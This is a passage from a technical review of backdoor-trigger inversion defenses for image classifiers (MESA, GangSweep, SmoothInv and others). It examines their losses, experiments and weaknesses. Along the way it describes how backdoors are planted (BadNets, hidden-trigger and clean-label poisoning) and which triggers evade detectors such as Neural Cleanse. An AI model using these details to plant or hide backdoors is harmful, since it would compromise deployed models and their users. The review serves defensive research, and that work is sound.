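The first average is over triggers paired with the noise that produced them, while the second pairs triggers with unrelated noise z′. If the generator ignores its noise, the two kinds of pairs look alike, and the right-hand side cannot exceed zero. If T can score matched pairs at 2 and mismatched pairs at 0, the right-hand side is 2, which is about the entropy of seven equally likely triggers. Training T to increase the right-hand side brings that side closer to the true value.

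Belghazi and colleagues proposed the estimator partly to keep GANs from collapsing onto a few outputs. In MESA, the estimator's statistics network replaces the discriminator. MESA trains both the generator and the statistics network to increase the same quantity, so they do not compete as a GAN's two networks do.

Equating mutual information with entropy is exact when the triggers come from a finite list. But pixel values are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity whose value is known is minus infinity, not zero, so the mutual information can be infinite. Belghazi and colleagues note that it is unbounded in theory, and they limit the gradients so that this term does not overwhelm the rest of the loss. In principle, a generator could also score well by encoding its noise in tiny differences between almost identical triggers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether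 it covers the set evenly.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on one backdoored model by setting α to 0, 0.1 and 10, with β at 0.8, and drawing 2,000 triggers from each generator. With α at 0, which removes the entropy term, the triggers gathered at a few points. With α at 10, they spread so far that their average success rate was low, because many lay outside the set. Values between 0.1 and 1 worked well in practice. With α fixed at 0.1, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.8 and then 0.5 widened the range of triggers, and each wider range covered most of the narrower one, which roughly matched the theory.

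### What the theorem guarantees

Qiao and colleagues prove that an ideal version of MESA, in which each generator covers its set perfectly evenly, recovers the whole distribution. If a set has volume V in the space of pixel values, its generator's probability density is 1/V inside the set and zero outside, so multiplying the density by V gives 1 inside and zero outside. With ten thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, a trigger that succeeds 73% of the time lies in seven sets, so the products add up to 7, and dividing by ten gives 0.7. The result stays within one step, here 0.1, of the true success rate, and adding thresholds makes the steps smaller.

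The theorem converts success rates into a probability distribution by assuming that a trigger's density depends only on its success rate and always rises with it. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called this "somewhat idealistic", though reasonable for backdoors. The assumption works more like a definition, because nobody can observe a population of triggers and check how common each one is, and Qiao and colleagues accept that the relation between density and success rate can be chosen freely. The theorem also requires a very large number of thresholds, generators that reach the maximum entropy without leaving their sets, and mixing weights computed from the exact entropies.

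The implementation drops most of this theory. Qiao and colleagues leave the relation between density and success rate unspecified and pick three thresholds by hand, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. They then use one generator alone or mix all three in equal shares. The loss penalizes triggers that fall below the threshold but doesn't rule them out, and both the success rate and the entropy are approximations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the generators they trained. This matters little for repair, because the defender needs triggers varied enough to include one close to the attacker's but doesn't need their exact frequencies to be right.

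### Finding the target class

For the main experiments, Qiao and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 with 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They planted each backdoor by training it for ten more passes with the trigger placed at random positions on 1% of the images.

They used only 3 by 3 triggers made of black and white pixels. There are 2^9 = 512 such patterns, or 51 if rotations, mirror images and colour inversions count as the same pattern. They planted each of the 51 in a separate model, always with the same target class, and the attacks succeeded 98.7% of the time on average.

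The defender repeats MESA for every class and looks for one whose generated triggers succeed unusually often. With β at 0.8, the average success rate was always above 94.3% for the true target class and below 5.8% for the other classes. The success rate can exceed β because a trigger succeeds whenever the target class has the highest probability, even if it is below 0.8.

MESA fixes the trigger size and compares success rates, whereas Neural Cleanse requires every candidate trigger to work and compares their sizes. MESA's test compares each class separately with a fixed cutoff, so it doesn't need most classes to be free of backdoors. However, the result depends on assuming roughly the right trigger size. Large, colourful patches can also fool untampered classifiers, so many classes might score high if the defender allowed for a much bigger trigger.

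The gap between 5.8% and 94.3% is wide, but every model in the experiment had a backdoor. The only controls were the untouched classes in those models, so the experiment did not measure the false-alarm rate on clean models. MESA also has to train a new generator for each class, which would take a lot of computation for a model with thousands of classes. DeepInspect avoids this by using a conditional generator.

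### Why one recovered trigger can fail to repair a model

To repair a model, Qiao and colleagues retrained it for ten passes on 8,000 clean images, adding generated triggers to 1% of them and keeping the correct labels. They then tested the repaired model on 2,000 other images. As a baseline, they repaired each model ten times, each time with a single newly inverted trigger. This baseline imitates Neural Cleanse but searches directly for the trigger's nine pixels, without a mask, so it was also given the trigger's size.

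With the generator for β = 0.9, the attacker's trigger succeeded 3.4% of the time after the repair, averaged over the 51 models. Retraining on the attacker's actual trigger, which a real defender would not have, gave 2.4%. MESA's worst result was 5.9% at this threshold and 9.1% at any threshold. Single inverted triggers did about as well as MESA on some models, but on others the results varied greatly between runs, and in the worst run the attacker's trigger still succeeded more than 51% of the time. Repairing with MESA never reduced accuracy on clean images.

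A single inversion can miss the attacker's trigger. When Qiao and colleagues plotted the triggers that MESA recovered from a model backdoored with a checkerboard trigger, they found separate clusters. One contained the checkerboard and another its inverse, with black and white exchanged, and some transitional patterns lay in between. An inversion that ends at one of these patterns gives little information about the other. The inverse may work because the attacker had placed the trigger at random positions, and a checkerboard shifted by one pixel matches its inverse almost everywhere. Other triggers gave distributions with quite different shapes, and the triggers found by single inversions often looked little like the attacker's.

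The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the generator from the effect of using several triggers. When Qiao and colleagues mixed the three generators, they drew only ten triggers for the whole retraining, four from one generator and three from each of the others. Running single-trigger inversion ten times and retraining on all ten results together might give much of the same benefit, at least if the runs ended in different parts of the distribution. The baseline didn't test this, because it used its inverted triggers one at a time.

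One NeurIPS reviewer also objected that black-and-white patterns look unlike the images in CIFAR-10 and that some target classes may be easier to attack than others. An appendix to the paper covers ten triggers with random colours on CIFAR-10 and ten more on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the target class was also random. After the repair, these triggers succeeded about 2% of the time on average, less often than the black-and-white ones. The results therefore don't seem to depend on the colours or on the particular target class.

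### Larger triggers

MESA needs more information than DeepInspect. The defender must know the trigger's approximate size and how the attacker applies it, which here means overwriting a square of the image. The defender also needs clean images (Qiao and colleagues used 8,000), whereas DeepInspect generates its own. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation handles only triggers of a fixed shape and known size. They suggest removing this restriction with a convolutional generator, which is better suited to large patterns and would also output a transparency value for each pixel, so that it could produce triggers of any shape up to a maximum size.

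Another reviewer doubted that the method would scale to larger triggers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) provide some evidence on this in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They ran MESA on classifiers for two or five classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their triggers were 30 by 30 pixels, with 2,700 colour values each, a hundred times as many as in the original experiments. They planted the backdoors with BadNets and two attacks that keep plausible labels on the poisoned images.

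Sun and colleagues compared MESA with a method of their own. They first added a denoising network to the classifier and averaged its predictions over many noisy copies of each image, which makes faint perturbations less likely to change the result. They then computed large perturbations that changed the classifier's predictions on a few images. On a backdoored model, these perturbations often contained conspicuous patches of colour, and a person picked the most suspicious patches to use as triggers. The table gives the success rates.

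| Attack | Classes | Attacker's trigger | MESA's triggers | Hand-picked triggers | Randomly cropped patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 65.29% | 98.80% | 20.39% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 43.60% | 89.20% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 54.92% | 99.80% | 14.93% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 50.29% | 82.30% | 14.32% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.00% | 35.90% | 93.80% | 8.23% |
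| Clean label | 5 | 58.95% | 40.05% | 67.90% | 18.02% |

MESA's triggers worked far more often than random patches but never as often as the attacker's. MESA discards a generator if its triggers' average success rate is below the threshold β, so a defender using β = 0.8 would probably have discarded all six. MESA was the baseline in this comparison, and more tuning might have improved its results. At least one figure for the hand-picked triggers, 89.20%, is also the best of several attempts. Even so, the high success rates on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to the larger triggers.

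The same table supports the observation behind MESA. In all six models, Sun and colleagues found a trigger that worked better than the attacker's, often one that looked different. To check that this was a property of backdoored models, they had 15 volunteers make triggers with the same method. These triggers succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored models and 6% on clean ones. A backdoor therefore lets anyone who can analyse the model control it, not just the attacker.

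### Later repairs and what they leave behind

*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reuses MESA's generators in a repair method called BAERASER. It trains generators for every class and keeps the triggers whose success rate exceeds a cutoff. It then adjusts the model's weights to increase the loss for the target label on images with these triggers, which reverses the step that planted the backdoor. MESA instead trains the model on the correct labels for such images. Because increasing the loss alone would also make the model worse at classifying clean images, BAERASER also minimizes the error on clean images and penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for them. Liu, Fan and colleagues report that BAERASER lowers attack success rates by 98% on average and reduces accuracy by less than five points.

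They also claim that every pattern that passes the cutoff on the success rate is a real trigger, since an adversarial perturbation works on only one image. This claim is too strong, because universal perturbations work on many images and can also pass the cutoff.

Other researchers have looked for varied triggers without using a generator. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes TopoTrigger, which runs ordinary gradient-based inversion for several rounds and adds a loss term that makes the triggers differ from one another. A second term favours triggers made up of few connected pieces. Removing either term made detection worse, so varied triggers appear to help find backdoors as well as repair them.

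Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a repair that stops the attacker's trigger often doesn't remove the rest of the distribution of working triggers. They measured the average shift that the attacker's trigger causes in a network's internal features, then looked for small changes to an image that shifted the features in the same direction and led to the target label. On CIFAR-10, two existing repair methods reduced the success rate of the attackers' triggers to between 8% and 21%, but the changes they found still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Many also worked after retraining on the attacker's actual trigger, the procedure that Qiao and colleagues had treated as the ideal.

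These figures don't prove that the backdoors survived. Abad and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, which can fool clean networks too. They tested the attackers' triggers on clean models but give no success rates there for the new perturbations, so some of the 63% to 87% may be ordinary adversarial vulnerability. They say that a single alternative trigger that works across many images would be stronger evidence. MESA's generators produce triggers of this kind, and running MESA again on a repaired model would show whether any working triggers remain. Qiao and colleagues tested only the attacker's own trigger after their repairs, so their 3.4% may understate how much of the backdoor was left.

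## GangSweep, 2020: a generator that draws a mask for each image

Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and MESA all search for patterns that work on many images. The generator in *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) instead takes a clean image and outputs a change for that image alone, called a perturbation mask. The defender then checks whether the mask also works on other images. If it does, it may be a trigger. The mask holds the amounts to add to the pixel values, unlike a mask in Neural Cleanse, which holds opacities.

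Zhu and colleagues were particularly concerned about models with several triggers for the same target class. An attacker might plant more than one to make the attack more reliable, or split a large trigger into small pieces and scatter them over the image to hide it from people. A model that passes through several hands could also pick up triggers from different attackers. Neural Cleanse handles such models poorly; a single run recovered only one of nine triggers.

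### Training the generator

The generator G is a type of residual network that earlier work used to convert images from one style to another. Its output, scaled to values between 0 and 1, is the mask that the defender adds to the image x. As in DeepInspect, the frozen suspect model f replaces a GAN's discriminator, so the defender needs white-box access. GangSweep trains a new generator for each class, whereas DeepInspect trains one conditional generator for all classes.

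Because the generator receives the image, it can adjust what it adds to suit the brightness of the pixels there, which DeepInspect's generator can't do. But if the masks contain no negative values, as the description implies, GangSweep can only brighten pixels and can't reproduce a dark trigger on a light background.

The loss has two terms. For a candidate class t, the first is

L_adv = max( max_{i≠t} f(x + G(x))_i − f(x + G(x))_t , k )

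where f(x + G(x))_i is the probability that the model gives to class i. The term measures how far class t trails the most probable other class. Zhu and colleagues set k to 0, so the term drops to zero as soon as class t is ahead, however narrowly. The second term is the average size of the masks:

L_pert = E[‖G(x)‖₂]

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared mask values. The total loss is

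L = L_pert + αL_adv

The weight α is 2 in the first iteration. After that, α is 1/2 whenever L_pert is larger than L_adv and 2 whenever L_pert is smaller, so training concentrates on the larger term.

Suppose the generator is learning to turn a 2 into an 8. The model gives the altered image a probability of 0.8 for 2 and 0.1 for 8, so L_adv is 0.7. If the mask has a norm of 0.3, α is 2 and the loss is 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.7. Most of the loss comes from the L_adv term, so training strengthens the mask. Later, the probabilities are 0.5 for 2 and 0.4 for 8, and the norm is 0.9. L_adv is now 0.1, α switches to 1/2, and the loss is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Most of the loss now comes from the norm, so training mainly shrinks the mask.

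This rule works only if the two terms have similar sizes, and as printed they don't. L_adv is a difference between probabilities and can't exceed 1, but a white 4 by 4 square on a black background has a norm of √16 = 4. Adding a trigger that works perfectly would give a loss of 4, while leaving the image unchanged would give at most 2, so minimising the printed loss would produce no mask. The program presumably scaled one of the terms, for example by dividing the norm by the number of pixels or by using logits in L_adv, but Zhu and colleagues don't mention this.

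### Why the masks resemble the trigger

The loss does not require the masks for different images to be alike. In one example, Zhu and colleagues used an MNIST model whose trigger was a triangle in the lower right corner and whose target class was 8. The masks that turned a 2 and a 6 into an 8 were almost identical and showed the triangle. The masks that turned the same two digits into a 0, an uninfected class, looked random and differed from each other.

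In Zhu and colleagues' explanation, real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, often called the data manifold, and ordinary adversarial perturbations tend to push an image off it. A backdoored model, however, has trained on images containing the trigger, so the trigger becomes part of what it learns about the region around the target class. The generator compresses each image into a short code before drawing the mask, much like an auto-encoder. Zhu and colleagues argue that this bottleneck favours patterns close to the manifold, including the trigger.

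GangSweep compared its generator with three standard methods of computing an adversarial perturbation for a single image. The test model classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had a backdoor that made it label images with a 3 by 3 white square as "deer". For two pictures of cars, the standard methods produced perturbations of scattered pixels that differed between the pictures, whereas the generator's masks were similar to each other and resembled the trigger.

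The comparison is weak because Zhu and colleagues limited the standard methods to perturbations with a norm of 0.1. Drawing a white 3 by 3 square over pixels of medium brightness changes 27 colour values by 0.5 each, which gives a norm of 2.6. If they measured the norm on this scale, the standard methods could not have produced the trigger even if it was the best solution.

Neural Cleanse fits one mask to many images at once, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as fitting a mask to each image separately. When masks are fitted separately, nothing in the method favors reusing a pattern. GangSweep's generator uses the same weights for thousands of images, and this alone could make its masks similar. The experiments did not compare generators with wider and narrower bottlenecks, a test that would show whether the compression matters.

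Zhu and colleagues also plotted error surfaces, which show how the loss changes as the solution moves away from its current position. Neural Cleanse's surface had a large flat area around the minimum. They argue that the gradient vanishes there, so the search stops at the first trigger it reaches. GangSweep's surface was more like a bowl, especially for a model with several triggers.

These plots don't show that GangSweep is more likely to find every trigger. Their shapes aren't directly comparable, because GangSweep minimises its loss over the weights of a network, while the other method minimises a different loss over the entries of a mask and pattern. GangSweep's L_adv also becomes flat once class t is ahead. From that point, both methods have only a size penalty left to reduce, and a smaller mask doesn't necessarily show more triggers.

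### The detection rule

GangSweep first measures what Zhu and colleagues call persistence. For each candidate class t, the defender picks some images at random from every other class and generates a mask for each image. The defender then adds each mask to the other images of the same class and counts how often the model classifies the result as t. Ten images of the digit 2, for example, give 90 combinations, and the model must classify at least 81 of them as t to meet the 90% threshold. If no candidate class reaches the threshold, the defender accepts the model as clean.

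The defender swaps masks only within a class, so the persistence test can in principle detect a backdoor that works on images from one source class, without a separate search for every pair of classes. Universal perturbations can also pass it, so if at least one class reaches the threshold, GangSweep examines how the masks change the logits.

Let φ(x) be the logits for an image x and x′ the image with its mask. The shift variance is

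V = var(φ(x′) − φ(x))

A trigger should change the logits in much the same way for every image, so the variance of the changes across images should be small. If the target's logit rises by 9, 10 and 11 for three images, the variance is 0.67. If it rises by 2, 10 and 18, the variance is 42.7. Zhu and colleagues don't specify how they combine the variances of different logits into one number.

The shift distance compares the highest logit before and after adding the mask:

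D = max φ(x′) − max φ(x)

If an image has logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a trigger changes them to 1, 0 and 12, the distance is 8. An ordinary perturbation might change them to 2.9, 1 and 3, just enough to make the third logit the largest, for a distance of −1. In a clean traffic-sign model, the distances ranged from roughly −40 to −10. In a tampered model, the infected class differed from the others in having a small variance and a large distance.

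The defender converts both measures to scores, Z_V and Z_D, with Neural Cleanse's median-based formula, but keeps the sign of the distance from the median. The anomaly index is the average of Z_V and Z_D, and a class with an index above 2 counts as infected.

As printed, this rule has the wrong sign for Z_V, because an unusually small variance is suspicious but makes Z_V negative, which lowers the index. If Z_D is 6 and Z_V is −3, the index is 1.5, and the test misses a class that is suspicious on both measures. Reversing the sign of Z_V gives 4.5. Zhu and colleagues report positive scores under the name "shift similarity", so their program probably reversed the sign.

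The table below gives each measure's reported scores for three tampered models, with the classes it flagged in brackets.

| Dataset | Triggers | True target | Persistence | Shift distance | Shift similarity | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 1 | 1 | (1) | 8.1 (1, 7) | 1.37 (none) | 4.39 (1) |
| GTSRB | 2 | 37 | (37) | 7.47 (37) | 2.09 (38) | 3.63 (37) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | (0, 1, 2, 4) | 4.37 (4) | 1.48 (none) | 2.27 (4) |

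Only the combined index identified the true target class and no other in all three models. On CIFAR-10, three uninfected classes passed the persistence test, so masks that work across many images are not rare in classes without a backdoor. Shift distance flagged an extra class on ImageNet, and shift similarity never identified the true target.

The variance contributed little to the combined result. Since the index is an average, we can calculate the infected class's similarity score from the other two figures. It is 2 × 3.63 − 7.47 = −0.21 on the traffic signs and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it is 0.68, assuming the distance of 8.1 belongs to class 1. A class at the median scores zero, so the infected classes had fairly ordinary variances in these models, despite the pattern Zhu and colleagues describe.

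Averaging the distance score with a score near zero roughly halves it, which has the same effect as raising its cutoff from 2 to 4. The defender could also have found the right class in all three models without using the variance, by requiring high persistence and a shift distance above 2.

### Detection compared with Neural Cleanse

Zhu and colleagues used five datasets and three attacks. They planted backdoors in the digit, traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 models with BadNets, and in a face recogniser (VGG-Face) with TrojanNN. They used the hidden trigger attack for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its poisoned training images look like ordinary images of the target class and keep their correct labels, but their internal features resemble those of source-class images with the trigger. The trigger appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. This attack worked well only on images from a single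 source class, and its success rate was 76.8%, compared with at least 97.1% for the other attacks.

The researchers repeated each detection experiment ten times and averaged the results. In their chart of anomaly indices, every tampered model scored above 2 and every clean model scored below 2. But the chart omits VGG-Face, one of the five datasets. It is also unclear how a defender would compute persistence on VGG-Face, because the test needs at least two images from the same class and the listed image set has 2,622 images for 2,622 people, or one per person on average. The experiments therefore don't show that GangSweep detects backdoors in models with thousands of classes.

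In further tests on traffic signs, Zhu and colleagues used the Firefox logo as the trigger and varied its size and transparency.

| Trigger | GangSweep index | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|
| Logo, 4 × 4 pixels | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| Logo, 8 × 8 pixels | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| Logo, 12 × 12 pixels | 8.47 | 1.8 (missed) |
| Logo, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.55 | 1.6 (missed) |
| Whole image, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
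| Whole image, transparency 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 (and one extra class) |
| Whole image, transparency 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 (missed) |
| Whole image, transparency 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 (missed) |

GangSweep identified the target class in all eight models, while Neural Cleanse flagged four. Zhu and colleagues say Neural Cleanse missed the others because it relies on mask size. GangSweep limits the size of its masks during training but doesn't compare sizes between classes, which gives it an advantage against attackers who use large or faint triggers.

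Some of the margins were narrow, however. GangSweep's index was 2.55 for the largest logo, 2.10 for the most transparent one and 2.27 for the CIFAR-10 model with four triggers. If these are averages over ten runs, some single runs may well have fallen below 2, and a defender would normally run the test once. Judging by these scores, a slightly larger or fainter logo could also escape detection.

The scores don't rise or fall steadily with size, which suggests that they vary considerably between models. Three values (8.47, 1.8 and 1.6) appear in both the size and the transparency tests, although the models and target classes differed. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

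Neural Cleanse did worse here than in its original tests on traffic signs, where Wang and colleagues detected white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels. The coloured logo may be harder to recover, or the settings may have been less suitable. *TABOR* (2019), which adds further penalties to the same kind of search, reports that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged a clean model. Zhu and colleagues considered TABOR difficult to tune but did not test it. They also did not compare GangSweep with DeepInspect or MESA.

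GangSweep took 913 seconds to examine a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 653 seconds for Neural Cleanse, but on VGG-Face it was 8.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse. GangSweep trains a separate generator for each class, unlike DeepInspect, which shares one between classes, so its running time should grow in proportion to the number of classes, as Neural Cleanse's does. The speedup on VGG-Face may come from using fewer training steps, since each generator needed fewer than 15 passes over the images. Zhu and colleagues give no absolute times for VGG-Face and don't say whether they used Neural Cleanse's shortcut for large models.

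### Several triggers for one class

Zhu and colleagues tested whether GangSweep recovers more than one trigger by comparing its masks with those of Neural Cleanse on three kinds of model. When the model had a single trigger in the bottom right corner, both methods largely recovered it, although Neural Cleanse placed it slightly off. When two triggers were used together in the bottom corners, GangSweep's masks showed both, while those of Neural Cleanse showed only the one on the right. In the third kind of model, the attacker stamped each poisoned image in either the left or the right corner, chosen at random. GangSweep's masks again showed both triggers, while Neural Cleanse found a pattern somewhere else.

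The third result is surprising, because one square is enough to set off that backdoor and adding a second makes the mask larger. The way each method measures size may explain it. Neural Cleanse adds up the entries of the mask, so one full-strength square of 4 by 4 pixels has a size of 16, and so do two half-strength squares. Under GangSweep's norm, on a black background, one full-strength square in a single colour channel has a size of 4, but for two half-strength squares the size is √8, or about 2.8. If two faint squares together activate the backdoor, GangSweep's loss is lower when the mask shows both. The benefit would then come from the norm and not the generator, and Neural Cleanse with the same norm might find both triggers too.

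Recovering more triggers should help with repair. Zhu and colleagues retrained tampered CIFAR-10 models for three passes on clean images and images with generated masks, all with correct labels. The models had one trigger, two triggers, four triggers in the four corners, or a trigger that moved between two corners. After the repair, the attack success rate was below 1% in all four cases. Repairs with Neural Cleanse's masks worked less well.

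GangSweep also tests attackers who transform the whole image after adding the trigger. For instance, a horizontal flip moves a trigger from the right corner to the left. The table shows attack success rates after the repair.

| Transformation | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 7.80% |
| Shrinking the image and padding the edges | 1.60% | 18.8% |
| Horizontal flip | 0.60% | 74.9% |

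The comparison may be unfair to Neural Cleanse if it was run only once on each model. Wang and colleagues had recommended repeating the search after each repair to find triggers that the previous run missed. In their test with nine triggers, three rounds reduced the success rate of every trigger to below 5%. Zhu and colleagues don't mention repeating the search. GangSweep's advantage may therefore be that it needs only one round, while Neural Cleanse needs several. Repeated rounds help only if the first search finds a relevant trigger.

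The triggers in these tests were also very similar, all white squares in different corners. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) examined a harder case, models with up to ten types of trigger each, including fixed patterns and changes that vary from image to image. They tested four detection methods, including Neural Cleanse. The detectors had some success when all the triggers led to the same class but struggled when the poisoned images had many target labels, and none reliably identified the targets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* still lists several triggers with a shared target label among the cases that trigger inversion can struggle with. GangSweep's results with up to four white squares don't show that it would do better on such models.

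### How much clean data the method needs

GangSweep needs clean images to train the generators, measure persistence and repair the model. Zhu and colleagues' claim that it "eliminates the reliance on the access to training data" could suggest otherwise. The table lists the images available for each dataset and the results of the repair.

| Dataset | Clean images | Attack success rate before and after | Accuracy before and after |
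|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 99.8% → 0.24% | 98.9% → 99.1% |
| GTSRB | 12,630 | 98.9% → 0.15% | 97.4% → 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 99.0% → 0.44% | 82.5% → 91.4% |
| VGG-Face | 2,622 | 97.1% → 5.60% | 70.8% → 80.6% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 1,000 | 76.8% → 9.60% | 96.1% → 98.0% |

For MNIST and the traffic signs, these numbers match the sizes of the full test sets. Zhu and colleagues say the defender has a small validation set, but they don't report how many images they used for each generator or how well detection works with fewer. GangSweep needs more data than DeepInspect, and its data requirements aren't clearly lower than those of Neural Cleanse, which also works without the training set.

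To repair the VGG-Face and ImageNet models, Zhu and colleagues retrained them on every available clean image. They list no separate test images, so they may have tested the repaired models on images used in the retraining. That would help explain why the repaired face recogniser was more accurate than the original model without a backdoor, at 80.6% compared with 74.0%. The success rates of 5.60% and 9.60% could then be too low.

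On CIFAR-10, retraining used only a tenth of the images. Memorising them all would raise the model's measured accuracy by less than two points, but it rose by nine. The original model was probably undertrained, since Qiao and colleagues reached 95.0% with the same type of network. The extra training may therefore have improved it regardless of the backdoor.

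## Detection with few clean images or none, 2021 to 2025

MESA and GangSweep used thousands of clean images, while DeepInspect made its own by inverting the model. Between 2021 and 2025, several groups looked for other ways to test or repair a model with little or no clean data, and some stopped using a generator.

### Why the search needs clean images

To find a pattern p that makes the model f predict class t, a trigger search minimises the average loss over N reference images,

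L(p) = (1/N) Σ_i loss(t, f(x_i + p))

together with a penalty on the size of p. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on an image where the pattern works and 5 where it doesn't. With 100 images, a pattern that works on only one of them has an average loss of 4.95, so the optimiser keeps looking for something that works on most of them. With a single image, the same pattern has a loss of 0.1 and the search can stop there. The result may be an ordinary adversarial perturbation. These exist for every class and can be smaller than the attacker's trigger, so comparing sizes no longer reveals the target class.

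Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, ran Neural Cleanse with one image on four backdoored models. They gave it the correct target class, but the patterns it produced had average success rates of only 0% to 16%. Two of the models came from an attack that had already evaded Neural Cleanse, and the comparison did not include runs with more images, so the single image may not be the only reason for the low rates.

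### What each method uses

Later methods need less clean data. T-Miner (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) tests text classifiers with random strings of words. DHBE (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) repairs image classifiers with images from a generator. SmoothInv, by Sun and Kolter, recovers a trigger from one image. B3D, AEVA and DeBackdoor use some clean images but don't need the model's weights.

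| Method | Reference data | Access to the model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInspect (2019) | 5 inverted images per class in its timing test | Weights | One conditional generator |
| MESA (2019) | 8,000 clean images | Weights | Separate generators for each class |
| GangSweep (2020) | 1,000 to 12,630 clean images | Weights | One generator per class |
| T-Miner (2021) | Random word sequences | Weights | Text generator |
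| B3D (2021) | A small set of clean images | Confidence scores | None |
| AEVA (2021) | 40 clean images per class | Labels only | None |
| SmoothInv (2023) | One clean image, plus others to check the result | Weights | None, or a ready-made denoiser |
| DHBE (2023) | None | Weights | Two generators |
| DeBackdoor (2025) | 32 clean images | Confidence scores | None |

These are the numbers the researchers used, which may be more than the methods need. Yan and colleagues ran MESA's repair with 1,000 clean images, an eighth of the original number, and it still worked well. The table also mixes totals with per-class counts. AEVA's 40 images per class add up to 400 for CIFAR-10 but 104,880 for a face recogniser with 2,622 identities.

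The reference images don't always have to resemble the training data. Sun and Kolter recovered triggers from a model whose backdoor responded to nine pixels in the top left corner. The patterns they obtained from an all-white or all-black image succeeded 100% of the time, while those from two photographs with uneven backgrounds in that corner succeeded 82% and 75% of the time. But finding a backdoor that works only on images from certain classes requires reference images from those classes, so a blank image would probably not reveal it.

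Reference images could also contain the attacker's trigger. A few such images should do little harm in a trigger search, because the model already assigns them to the target class and the clean images still determine which pattern the search finds. Repair is more vulnerable, because retraining on poisoned images with the attacker's label teaches the model the backdoor again. Qiao and colleagues planted their backdoors by putting triggers on 1% of the training images. They used 8,000 images for repair, so 80 poisoned images among them would match that rate.

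In the scenario that Popovic and colleagues consider, the defender gets the reference images from the attacker, who ships a few clean samples with the model for validation. They assume that these samples are suitable for the test, but an attacker whose backdoor works only on one source class could leave that class out of the samples.

Inverted images have a related problem, because they come from the suspect model. Gradient descent changes an image in any way that raises the probability of a class, and for the target class that may include drawing the trigger. Yan and colleagues used inverted images to train new models to copy the outputs of backdoored ones, and the new models often inherited the backdoor. The images may have contained the trigger, but the backdoor could also have passed through the original models' outputs. Triggers in inverted images may help explain why DeepInspect's repair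 left attack success rates of 7% to 10% with inverted images but about 3% with clean ones.

### SmoothInv: one image and a smoothed classifier

SmoothInv builds on the earlier work in which Sun, Agarwal and Kolter computed large perturbations and picked out suspicious patches by hand. It first replaces the model F by an average over noisy copies of the image:

G(x) = (1/N) Σ_i F(x + δ_i)

Each δ_i is random Gaussian noise, and N is 40. An adversarial perturbation that depends on the exact pixel values of one image tends to stop working when noise changes those values, but a trigger the model has learned to recognise should still work. For the model with the nine-pixel trigger, the attacker's success rate was 99.3% without noise and 94.9% after smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

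The defender then looks for a change p to the single image that minimises

−log G(x + p)_t, subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε

in 400 steps of gradient descent. There is no mask and no penalty to balance, only the limit ε, which Sun and Kolter set to 5 or 10. They also tried removing the noise with a diffusion model, a generative network trained on ImageNet photographs, before passing each copy to the classifier. SmoothInv worked better without it, probably because denoising also weakened the trigger.

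The triggers in the four test models were a polygon, a 30 by 30 square, nine pixels and a single pixel. The table gives average success rates for patterns recovered from ten starting images, with the target class known.

| Pattern | Polygon | Square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's trigger | 100% | 54.0% | 99.3% | 79.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |
| TopoTrigger | 28.4% | 22.0% | 0% | 4.4% |
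| Gradient descent without smoothing | 36.0% | 54.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| SmoothInv with diffusion model | 72.0% | 83.2% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| SmoothInv without diffusion model | 88.0% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Smoothing helped on all four models. But on the two with the smallest triggers, gradient descent on the unsmoothed model already succeeded about 84% of the time, so a pattern found from one image doesn't always fit only that image. Part of SmoothInv's advantage over Neural Cleanse, which minimises the trigger's size, may come from how large a change SmoothInv allows. The attacker's single pixel changes an image by about 1.04, while SmoothInv could change it by up to 5 or 10 on the same scale.

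The defender can recover a pattern from one image but needs more images to use it for detection. Trigger sizes can't be compared because every class has the same size limit. Sun and Kolter instead add each class's pattern to other clean images and identify the target as the class whose pattern also works on them. They also ran eight combinations of noise level and size limit and reported the pattern with the highest success rate, which requires other images to measure. The method identified the correct class in all four models, but all four had backdoors, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Sun and Kolter leave detection to future work.

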